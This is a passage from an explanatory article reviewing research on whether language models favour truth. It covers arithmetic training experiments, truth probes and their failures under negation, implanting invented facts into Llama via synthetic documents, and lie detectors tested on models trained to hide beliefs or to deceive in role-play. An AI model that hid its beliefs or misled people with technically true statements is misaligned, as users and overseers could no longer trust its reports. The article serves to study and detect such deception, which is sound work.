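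Krestnikov also trained models on a related set of arithmetic problems without any wrong solutions, where the share of probability given to correct solutions should be close to 100%. The largest model scored 99.7%, but the smallest scored only 64.1%, because it gave over a third of the probability to errors it had never seen. The smallest models' low shares therefore don't mean that they prefer falsehood, and could hide a small preference for truth. On a second set of problems, where each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution, models with at least 12 million parameters preferred correct solutions to random errors, and the share reached 59.4% at 86 million.

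None of the models preferred correct answers to those from the single false rule. Each problem has only one possible wrong answer here, so the result doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among errors. The shares were slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

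When the false rule is more common than the correct one, the model prefers the false rule. The smallest model preferred the false version in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. When the errors were random, the preference for truth persisted even when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four different errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model's share of correct solutions was 36.1%, compared with a baseline of 20%.

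Krestnikov found a similar lack of preference with text from Wikipedia. In half of the paragraphs, a program had replaced names consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models chose the original paragraph over the altered one 46–49% of the time. With random replacements, they chose the original about 70% of the time, but that figure is uninformative because nobody could list all the possible replacements, and a model that only copied frequencies would have chosen the original in almost every comparison.

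The models also had to solve new problems by writing out their most likely answers. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8%, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule. This difference matters in practice, but it doesn't show a larger preference for truth. As with answer voting, the correct answer can be the most likely one simply because the errors are scattered, even if the errors are more probable in total.

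These results qualify Kelly's hypothesis that language models are biased towards truth because true facts support one another. The training objective gave the largest model a small bias against errors that don't fit together, but no bias against a false rule that works equally well everywhere. In real text, a false rule may also clash with other facts. In another test, Krestnikov added steps that checked the results of the false rule against other parts of mathematics. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% for the smallest models and from 51.4% to 60.5% for the largest. The increase is consistent with Kelly's hypothesis, but Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share, so part of it may come from the same flaw in pair accuracy.

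### Three withdrawn claims and an exception

Krestnikov has since withdrawn three stronger claims made in the first version of the paper. One was that models prefer truth at every size, which the aggregate share does not support. Another was that models actively favour coherent errors, but those solutions were just shorter.

The third claim was that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. The main evidence came from experiments that chose one of several false rules at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47.0% with one false rule to 79.1% with two, but the aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90.1% while the aggregate share fell to 38.7%. Adding rules divided the false probability among more answers without moving any of it to the correct one.

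A second experiment used a single false rule that multiplied two numbers correctly and then added an offset from a table, so the rule took longer to describe as the table grew. In a model with 86 million parameters, increasing the table from 1 to 64 entries raised the correct answer's share from 55.6% to 71.8% when it was compared only with the error in the training text. When it was compared with all possible errors, its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many offsets, so any one wrong answer gets little of it.

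The one-entry table is an exception to the main finding. It is a single coherent rule that adds the same number every time, yet the correct answer had a share above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% in the largest. Models can therefore favor the correct answer over a systematic falsehood. Lengths were matched, and there was only one possible error. The rule changes only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the later steps correct. Perhaps a false rule competes less well when the rest of the derivation is correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

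### False answers that a model can learn to predict

Another experiment changed how predictable the errors were. The wrong answer was again the correct product plus an offset, this time taken from a fixed table of ten offsets. In the learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset. If the offset for the digit 4 is 7, then the answer to 14 × 6 becomes 84 + 7, or 91. In a harder version, the offset depended on all the numbers in the problem, and the models never learned the rule.

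For all versions except the single false rule, the aggregate share was based on comparing the correct answer with the same kind of list, which had about 17 possible errors per problem. The test problems were new to the models. Most of these models used the design of Qwen3, a more recent model family from Alibaba, and had up to 3.08 billion parameters.

| Wrong answers in training | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
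|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| Selected by a pattern the model can't learn | 56.1% | 54.8% | not run | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Selected by one visible digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The preference for truth disappears when the model can predict which error will appear. When the offset depended on the sum of two or three digits, a rule that is harder to learn, the share was 48–49%, between the extremes. This suggests that predictability matters more than the number of constants in a false rule.

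However, a share below 50% may mean only that the model became less certain of the arithmetic, not that it came to favour the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had a share of about 64% against the selected error alone. Together with the aggregate share of 43.4%, this implies very roughly that the selected error got 24% of the probability and the other errors got 32% between them. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models, so we can't distinguish between these explanations. The learnable and random versions also used different problems.

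The results also call for caution because one author ran all the experiments, mostly on synthetic mathematics, and many of the larger models had only two training runs. On new problems, the preference against random errors appeared clearly only in the Qwen3 design. A model of about the same size with the older GPT-2 design scored 51.2%, barely above the baseline. Even a model with 3 billion parameters is far smaller than today's leading models. However, the code and the results of individual runs are public, and the paper includes an unusually open account of which earlier conclusions failed.

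### Truthful personas

In Krestnikov's main experiment, nothing identifies the source of a solution. But ordinary text comes from many sources, such as encyclopedias and conspiracy sites, and some are right more often than others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that a language model uses these differences to separate truth from falsehood. Sources that tend to be truthful share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, so a model can group them into a truthful persona. When a text seems to come from that group, the model can predict a truthful continuation even on an unfamiliar topic.

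They first tested this with Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A probe on its activations at the end of a TruthfulQA question predicted whether its answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. Since the model hadn't written the answer yet, the probe must have used something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

They then fine-tuned the model on some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. The questions were factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't teach the model that one day's weather says little about the climate. The table gives the percentage of answers that the researchers themselves judged truthful.

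| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA | A separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers from TruthfulQA | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers from TruthfulQA | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 15.2% | 45.3% |

With an automatic judge, the improvement on TruthfulQA was larger, from 39.0% to 74.4%. The trivia result suggests the gain didn't come from practice at answering questions. But Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model could have learned to be sceptical of the question. On the separate set, truthful fine-tuning added only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. Training on untruthful answers had a clearer effect on that set.

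The researchers built an artificial world of arithmetic to find out what properties the training data must have. Each text begins with an agent's name, followed by an equation. Each operator has two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose at random which one counts as true. In one version of the data, some agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, while others use it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, agents differ in which operators they are truthful about, so no group is generally truthful.

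Models could generalize an agent's truthfulness to an operator they had never seen that agent use, but only when the training data contained a group of truthful agents. Without such a group, the model predicted false answers for the most truthful agent in the test, whose closest match in the training data used the false meaning of that operator. Probes for truthfulness also did better when the training data included the group.

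The choice of which meaning was "true" did not affect the structure of the data. If the researchers had swapped the labels, the models would have learned an untruthful persona in the same way. The models learned which agents go together, and we know which group is truthful only because the researchers defined which meanings were true. CCS has a similar problem in choosing which end of its direction means "true".

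Joshi and colleagues also used probes to recover both answers from the model's activations. The probes recovered the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false one 79–96%, whichever kind of agent the text named. Control probes for an unrelated operation scored below 50%. The model seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent. Finding a correct answer inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model represents it as true.

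This artificial world makes the task easier in some ways. It labels every agent explicitly, whereas a model trained on real text has to infer the source. True and false answers are also about equally hard to compute. In real text, the shared features could be superficial, such as formality, and the model would then attribute a well-written falsehood to the truthful persona.

### How a truth encoding can emerge

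In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show that a truth direction can develop even without identifiable sources, if true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

Each training example contains two facts, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both answers are correct, so the example contains "Paris" and "British". Otherwise, random answers replace both. If a model can detect that the first answer is wrong, it can predict that the second will be random too. If it can't tell whether the first answer is correct, it has to assign the correct second answer a probability of about ρ every time.

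When there are many possible answers, the clue reduces the average loss on the second answer by the binary entropy of ρ,

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is one bit if half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even the smaller benefit was enough for a one-layer model to learn to separate true examples from false ones. Trained on data that was 99% true, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but for a long time afterwards it still predicted the correct second answer whether or not the first was true. At around 7,500 batches, a direction separating true examples from false ones appeared quite suddenly, and the model became less confident in the correct second answer after a false first one.

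The model detects the falsehood by comparing the answer in the text with the one it has memorised. In a simplified version that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed mathematically, the vectors for a subject and its memorised answer partly cancel. A different answer cancels less, so false examples produce longer vectors. The model then rescales all the vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can use. The rescaling also makes the model's next prediction sharper after a true statement than after a false one.

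This mechanism requires some false examples. The fully trained model developed no truth direction when every example was true, but it did when 99.9% were true. The mechanism also requires the model to have memorised an answer to compare with. "True" here means the answer most common for that subject in training. If most of the training text placed Paris in Italy, the mechanism should mark "Paris is in France" as false.

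Ravfogel and colleagues looked for co-occurrence in news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the labelled events were marked as certainly not having happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support for the hypothesis because the labels record how the article presents an event. An article that correctly reports that no attack took place would also count.

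Tests on language models give better support. Small models trained on English sentences with the same structure developed truth directions in the same two stages. In Llama 3 8B, which had ordinary training, the correct answer to a question was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations along its truth direction tended to make the correct answer more likely again, so the model's predictions depend on this direction.

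The false answers in the artificial data were random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they support one another. The data also left out logical connections between facts, such as the rule linking Paris, France and Europe. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and describe their mechanism as one of several that could produce a truth direction.

### Invented facts in larger models

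Teaching a finished model something false takes less compute than training a large model from scratch on controlled text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 invented facts. Unlike Krestnikov, they didn't control what the model had already learned, but they chose facts that should vary in how plausible they were to the model.

| Kind of falsehood | Example |
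|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each invented fact, Slocum's team wrote a description of a world in which it is true, with supporting details and consequences. Another language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The team fine-tuned the model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The invented facts are therefore false but coherent, and each has many documents supporting it. The team compared this method with putting the false fact in the prompt and with directly editing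 the parts of the model that store it.

They call the result belief depth and measure it in three ways. The first is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is whether the model keeps asserting the fact when challenged, including after a warning that it has just learned something false and during a four-turn debate with another model. The third is whether the model's activations represent the fact as they represent true ones.

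Training on synthetic documents and prompting both led models to use most of the invented facts in related tasks, while direct editing mostly failed. The first two methods differed when the models were challenged. One invented fact was that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022, when they actually rejected the proposal. After a warning that its training had included something false, the prompted model gave the real result, but the model trained on documents still said that the amendment had passed and cited the invented margin of 52% to 48%.

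Longer reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, think for up to 1,200 tokens and look for contradictions. It rarely changed its answer while reasoning. In debates, models often defended the false fact with supporting details from the documents. A model can use a coherent set of falsehoods to answer objections, so asking it to check its own consistency may lead it to repeat them.

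### What probes found

The standard probe learned from labeled examples to separate true from false answers to general-knowledge questions. Slocum and colleagues then applied it to pairs of statements, one with the invented fact and one with the real fact, and counted how often it marked the invented one true and the real one false. The rate was high for most kinds of facts, except the egregious ones.

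It happened with the prompted models too, although they often abandoned the falsehood when challenged. The standard probe therefore didn't distinguish a lasting change from one that a single warning could undo. This seriously limits the use of such probes for catching a model's errors, and general checks on probes need to allow for it.

They also designed a harder test to find any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and the test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. A probe trained on 59 of these 60 topics then classified statements about the remaining one. They included the true implanted facts to keep the probe from treating every synthetic document as a sign of falsehood.

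This probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The most plausible falsehoods were therefore indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, at least to a linear probe in the layer tested.

The probe can succeed without the model disbelieving the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe partly responded to how hypothetical or unusual a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, which may have affected how the model represented the implanted facts. Training the probe also required labels showing which of the other implanted facts were false, and someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't have those labels.

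### Which falsehoods stayed shallow

Training was least effective at instilling the egregious false facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law would use it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. The training had changed some of the model's answers without replacing its earlier knowledge, which a test based only on direct questions would have missed.

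The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. It explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see what made them effective. Making them more consistent with the invented world and more direct in stating its facts had a large effect, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Replacing fictional people and institutions with famous ones, or removing all sources, made no real difference. This fits poorly with the persona hypothesis, under which trustworthy-looking sources should have more influence, although replacing technical terms with everyday language did weaken some results.

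Even a notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, weakened the model's belief in only the egregious falsehoods. The model could recognise the warning when asked about it, but it still learned the plausible falsehoods. Training failed for all the falsehoods only when it used conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that the falsehood was true. Slocum's team suggest that the model then learned the falsehood as part of a role, separate from its usual answers. This result fits the idea of personas better than the result about famous sources does.

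Models' resistance to egregiously false facts partly supports Kelly's view that a model has difficulty maintaining a falsehood that conflicts with everything else it has learned. An inverse cube law conflicts with planetary orbits, tides and much of physics, whereas a false result for a vote in Kansas conflicts with little else. But the inverse square law also appears far more often in ordinary training text than the true Kansas result does. Models might resist the false law because it contradicts so many other facts, or because they have seen the correct one so many times. Separating these explanations would require controlling the original training data as well as the synthetic documents.

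## Testing whether internal truth probes follow the truth

A supervised probe learns from truth labels, but in its training statements those labels may match many properties besides truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists several that would do about as well on simple facts. A probe might detect statements that are true and contain no negation, true and easy to verify online, or either true or asserted in textbooks. Better training data can rule out some of these properties, but not all, because people can only label statements they are sure about, and those tend to be widely believed and easy to check.

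Researchers can find out more about what a probe has learned in four steps:

1. Train it on labelled statements about some topics and test it on a topic left out of training.
2. Test it on negations, conjunctions, translations and rewordings.
3. Compare it with a measure of how probable the text is, especially on statements where the truth is the less probable text.
4. Move the model's activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change.

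The last step matters because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

### New topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, about half of them true. They trained a probe, a small neural network, on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. In the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Accuracy varied a lot by topic; with Llama 2, it was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements.

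Two controls make these results more convincing. The same kind of network trained on the outputs of BERT reached only 54%, so the wording of the statements probably didn't reveal which were true. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, the network fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it was too small to succeed by memorising.

They also showed why the probability of a sentence is a poor measure of its truth. OPT-6.7B gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", largely because the false sentence is shorter. The probe scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

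The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. These are a more realistic test than statements built from a template, since a user would want to check what the model writes. The probe was right at most 64% of the time, and it marked about 70% of the sentences true when only 49% were. Using some labelled sentences to choose a stricter threshold raised the best accuracy to 71%.

### Failure under negation

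Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30B and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers. For the last column, the training data included negated statements from the other topic and the original versions of the test statements.

| Test statements | Trained without negations | Trained with some negations |
|---|---|---|
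| Scientific facts | 81–83% | not tested |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | not tested |
| Negated companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that scores 37% must be detecting something that tends to go with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that this could be close association between words. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China."

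Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements together with their opposites transferred better than probes trained on the statements alone. They tested Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and transfer improved with model size. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the probes had found something general.

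The truth probes could still have been detecting plausibility. Among statements about Spanish words, truth and the probability of the text had a correlation of 0.95 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Negation reverses this relationship, and the correlation across negated statements about Spanish words was −0.89. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained another probe to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. This probe distinguished true from false statements well on the ordinary Spanish-word dataset, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were improbable, so plausibility alone can't explain the success of the truth probes.

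### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure under negation with two directions. They approximate the activations of a statement as

a = μ + τg + τpd,

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector d is sensitive to negation: it points from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones.

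Suppose we train a probe by subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. With ordinary statements only, this gives 2(g + d). For negated statements, the difference between true and false is 2(g − d). How well the probe separates negated statements depends on the product of the two,

4(g + d)·(g − d) = 4(|g|² − |d|²).

If g and d are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If d is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, which would explain scores below 50%. When the training data contains equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, d cancels out and the probe finds g.

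In Llama 3 8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 for ordinary and negated statements together. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from it that was 94% accurate on new topics, compared with 95% for ordinary logistic regression and 85% for CCS. The classifier also transferred to German and outperformed logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or". They found a similar pair of directions in models from Google and Mistral.

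They then tested the classifier on lies told in role-play. In one scenario, the model played an estate agent, either selling a house without pests or hiding a termite problem. Although the classifier was trained only on simple facts, it was 94% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The 94% figure covers 104 of 208 responses, because the researchers left out those they judged ambiguous or unsuitable. Each scenario had one version with an incentive to lie and one without. Most of the lies probably came from the version with the incentive, so a probe could have scored well partly by detecting the incentive.

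### Changing activations along the direction

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their models relied on the directions the probes found. They asked a model to label statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE, and added the truth direction to its activations at the end of each false statement. They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect, which is 0 if the answers don't change and 1 if the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

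For example, suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.3, it closes 0.9 of the 1.2 gap between the two averages, so the effect is 0.75. The same calculation works in reverse when researchers subtract the direction from true statements.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
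|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Number comparisons, difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on cities and negations classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model, the direction given by the simple difference of averages changed the answers much more than the other two directions did. A probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the direction the probe found.

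The last row shows that a direction's effect on a model's answers is also weak evidence that it represents truth. The direction for likely text is a poor guide to truth in general, but adding it made the 13-billion-parameter model call many false statements true. Truth and plausibility almost coincide in the Spanish statements, so changing either could change the answer. Repeating the test on negated statements, where the two conflict, would help to separate them. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements also can't distinguish truth from common belief. The mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues described would likewise mark the most common answer in the training data as true.

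### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The experiments described so far are now mostly out of date. They used models from 2024 or earlier and mainly short statements in a few fixed forms. Probes have done worse on the harder tests in more recent work.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rewrites statements so that they keep their meaning but look less like a model's training text. It then measures how well true and false statements can still be separated, across four model families and four datasets. The study compares a linear probe, a small neural network and the model's own probability that a statement is true. The last is a useful control because, if it also gets worse, the probes alone can't explain the decline. The paper concludes that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

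Context can also mislead probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character prompt. In that comparison, a probe can't rely on differences between prompts to separate true answers from false ones, as it may have been able to do in the estate agent test.

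In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. This test covered 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. The detectors all did much worse on 13 models trained to hide a belief. Cooney had used these models' written reasoning to check that they held the belief. A judge that read the reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, but Cooney notes that the check favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

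When a probe scores badly in a new context, the model's activations may no longer distinguish true from false, or they may do so along a different direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends keeping one probe fixed across all contexts and reporting its results beside those of probes retrained in each context. If the fixed probe falls below chance while the retrained one does well, the activations still distinguish true from false. The paper also recommends varying which output symbol stands for the correct answer. If "A" is always correct, a probe could succeed by detecting that the model is about to write "A".

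The direction that separates true from false statements can differ between subjects as well as contexts. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direction for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, although both kinds of statement shared a direction in the 70-billion-parameter version. Bürger and colleagues removed both of their truth directions from Llama 3's activations and found that another direction still separated true from false statements about cities. A probe trained on the remaining activations did not transfer to other topics.

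### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction, which leaves no place for statements the model has no information about. The second is that truth labels match what the model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model's training data may never have mentioned Bissau. The third is that probing only the last token is enough, although the information may appear earlier.

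Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative trains three classifiers, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and combines their results into three probabilities. Each training label applies to a whole statement, but the method searches for the few tokens that carry the information. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", it can use only "Latvia", because the statement isn't true or false until that word. The method also uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels designed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set containing both "true" and "false" indicates uncertainty.

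The researchers tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They wrote the "neither" statements using invented words, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary two-way probes did moderately well on the subject they were trained on but transferred poorly to the other two, and they often confidently marked the invented statements true or false. The three-way probe did better in all these respects.

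A probe might recognise the invented statements only because their words are unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that these statements need further checks before researchers can use them to represent gaps in a model's knowledge. The true and false labels still come from databases, so the method doesn't fully avoid the problem with Bissau.

They found that the directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite, and took this as evidence that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. But the design partly produces this result. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3), where the second number measures unfamiliarity. If we subtract from each group the average of the other two, the direction for "true" is (1.5, −1.5) and the direction for "false" is (−1.5, −1.5). These are perpendicular, even though truth and falsehood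 are opposites along the first axis.

To test whether the directions affect outputs, the researchers changed the activations just before a word such as "Latvia" and compared the change in that word's probability with the change for a random word. The standardised effect, which is on a different scale from Marks and Tegmark's, was 0.439 for the three-way probe, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' direction and 0.155 for a difference of averages. Bürger and colleagues' direction thus influenced the output almost as much as the three-way probe's did, although it transferred poorly in these tests.

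### When a probe and an output disagree

If a probe marks a statement false but the model outputs it anyway, it is tempting to call the output a lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at such cases in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early language models, and distinguished three kinds:

- In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. For example, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 when the answer is no, while the probe gives "no" 0.55.
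- In heterogeneity, the probe is better on some questions and the output is better on others.
- In what they call "deception", the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong.

The table shows accuracy for GPT-J on general yes/no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The last row uses a weighted average of the output and probe probabilities, with weights chosen on separate labelled examples.

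| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Both combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements between the probe and the output were confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", where the output was no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed that result a lot.

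The comparison also favours the probe because it learns from many labelled answers, while the model answers without examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of labelled data, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Much of the apparent gap between what a model represents internally and what it outputs may therefore come from the probe's extra training.

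A model can also output something false for reasons other than deception. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens. GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, but few true endings were possible after those words. Probability may also be split among many wordings of true completions, so that a single false completion is more probable than any of them.

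Liu and colleagues treat a confident disagreement as necessary for a lie but not sufficient, since lying also involves intent. However, Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, an estate agent who has avoided looking for termites could truthfully say that he has never seen any, and even a perfect truth probe would not flag the statement.

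### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief.

| Standard | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model could be expected to know | Compare it with truth labels |
| Coherence | Credences in related statements fit together | Check negations, compound statements and rewordings |
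| Uniformity | The same representation works across subjects | Test it on subjects left out of training |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Change the activations and watch the answers |

A model can have false beliefs, so a probe that detects those beliefs accurately will sometimes classify false statements as true. When the standard probe that Slocum and colleagues used classified invented facts as true, it failed as a test of truth, but it may have correctly detected what the model had come to believe.

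Uniformity is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in the middle. The more uniform a representation is, the more reason we have to trust it on subjects where we have no labels. They acknowledge that many philosophical accounts of belief don't require an internal representation, so a model without one could still have beliefs in some other sense.

Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper illustrates why a probe should find information that the model uses, with the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses his tips can make excellent forecasts, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them when he buys stocks. Likewise, a probe can turn a model's activations into accurate answers that the model itself doesn't use.

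The same paper describes a probe that is coherent but not accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30B with simple factual statements and their negations. In one layer, the probe's loss was only 0.003, close to the minimum of zero. Its outputs averaged 0.990 for ordinary statements and 0.012 for negated ones, which add up to almost exactly one. But its accuracy was just 57%, because it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Such a probe would correctly give "The earth is round" 0.99 and "The earth is not round" 0.01. It would give the same scores to "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", which is equally coherent but wrong.

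This probe would fail a broader coherence test because it classifies both "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat" as true. A probe that followed a consistent set of false beliefs, like those of Alice when she places Paris in Italy, would still pass.

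## Running a test that separates truth from consistency

To find out whether consistency training has made a model more truthful, we need questions on which truth and coherence favour different answers. The test below compares a finished model before and after such training:

1. State the claim, including the smallest change that would count.
2. Get truth labels from a source outside the model.
3. Choose statements, including false ones that fit together.
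4. Choose a score for how strongly the model favours each statement.
5. Fix the baselines, meaning the scores we would expect from a model with no preference for truth.
6. Run every version of the model on the same prompts.
7. Decide by a rule written down before the run.

### The claim and its truth labels

Suppose a developer trains a model with a consistency penalty and claims that it now favours true statements over false ones more strongly, even when the false ones have support. Testing this claim requires three models: the original, the version trained with the penalty and, as a control, a version given the same training without it. If each version is trained only once, the results apply only to those particular models, so a claim about the method in general needs several runs.

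The labels need a clear standard of truth. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced a benchmark of common misconceptions, counts a claim as true only if it describes "the literal truth about the real world". By this standard, "Libras have friendly personalities" is false, even if astrologers believe it. We should also record a source and a date for each label, because some facts change.

Another language model is a poor source of labels because different models share many errors. The knowledge base that supplied the facts for the consistency training is also a poor source, because a high score might then show only that the model had learned its training data.

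### Choosing the statements

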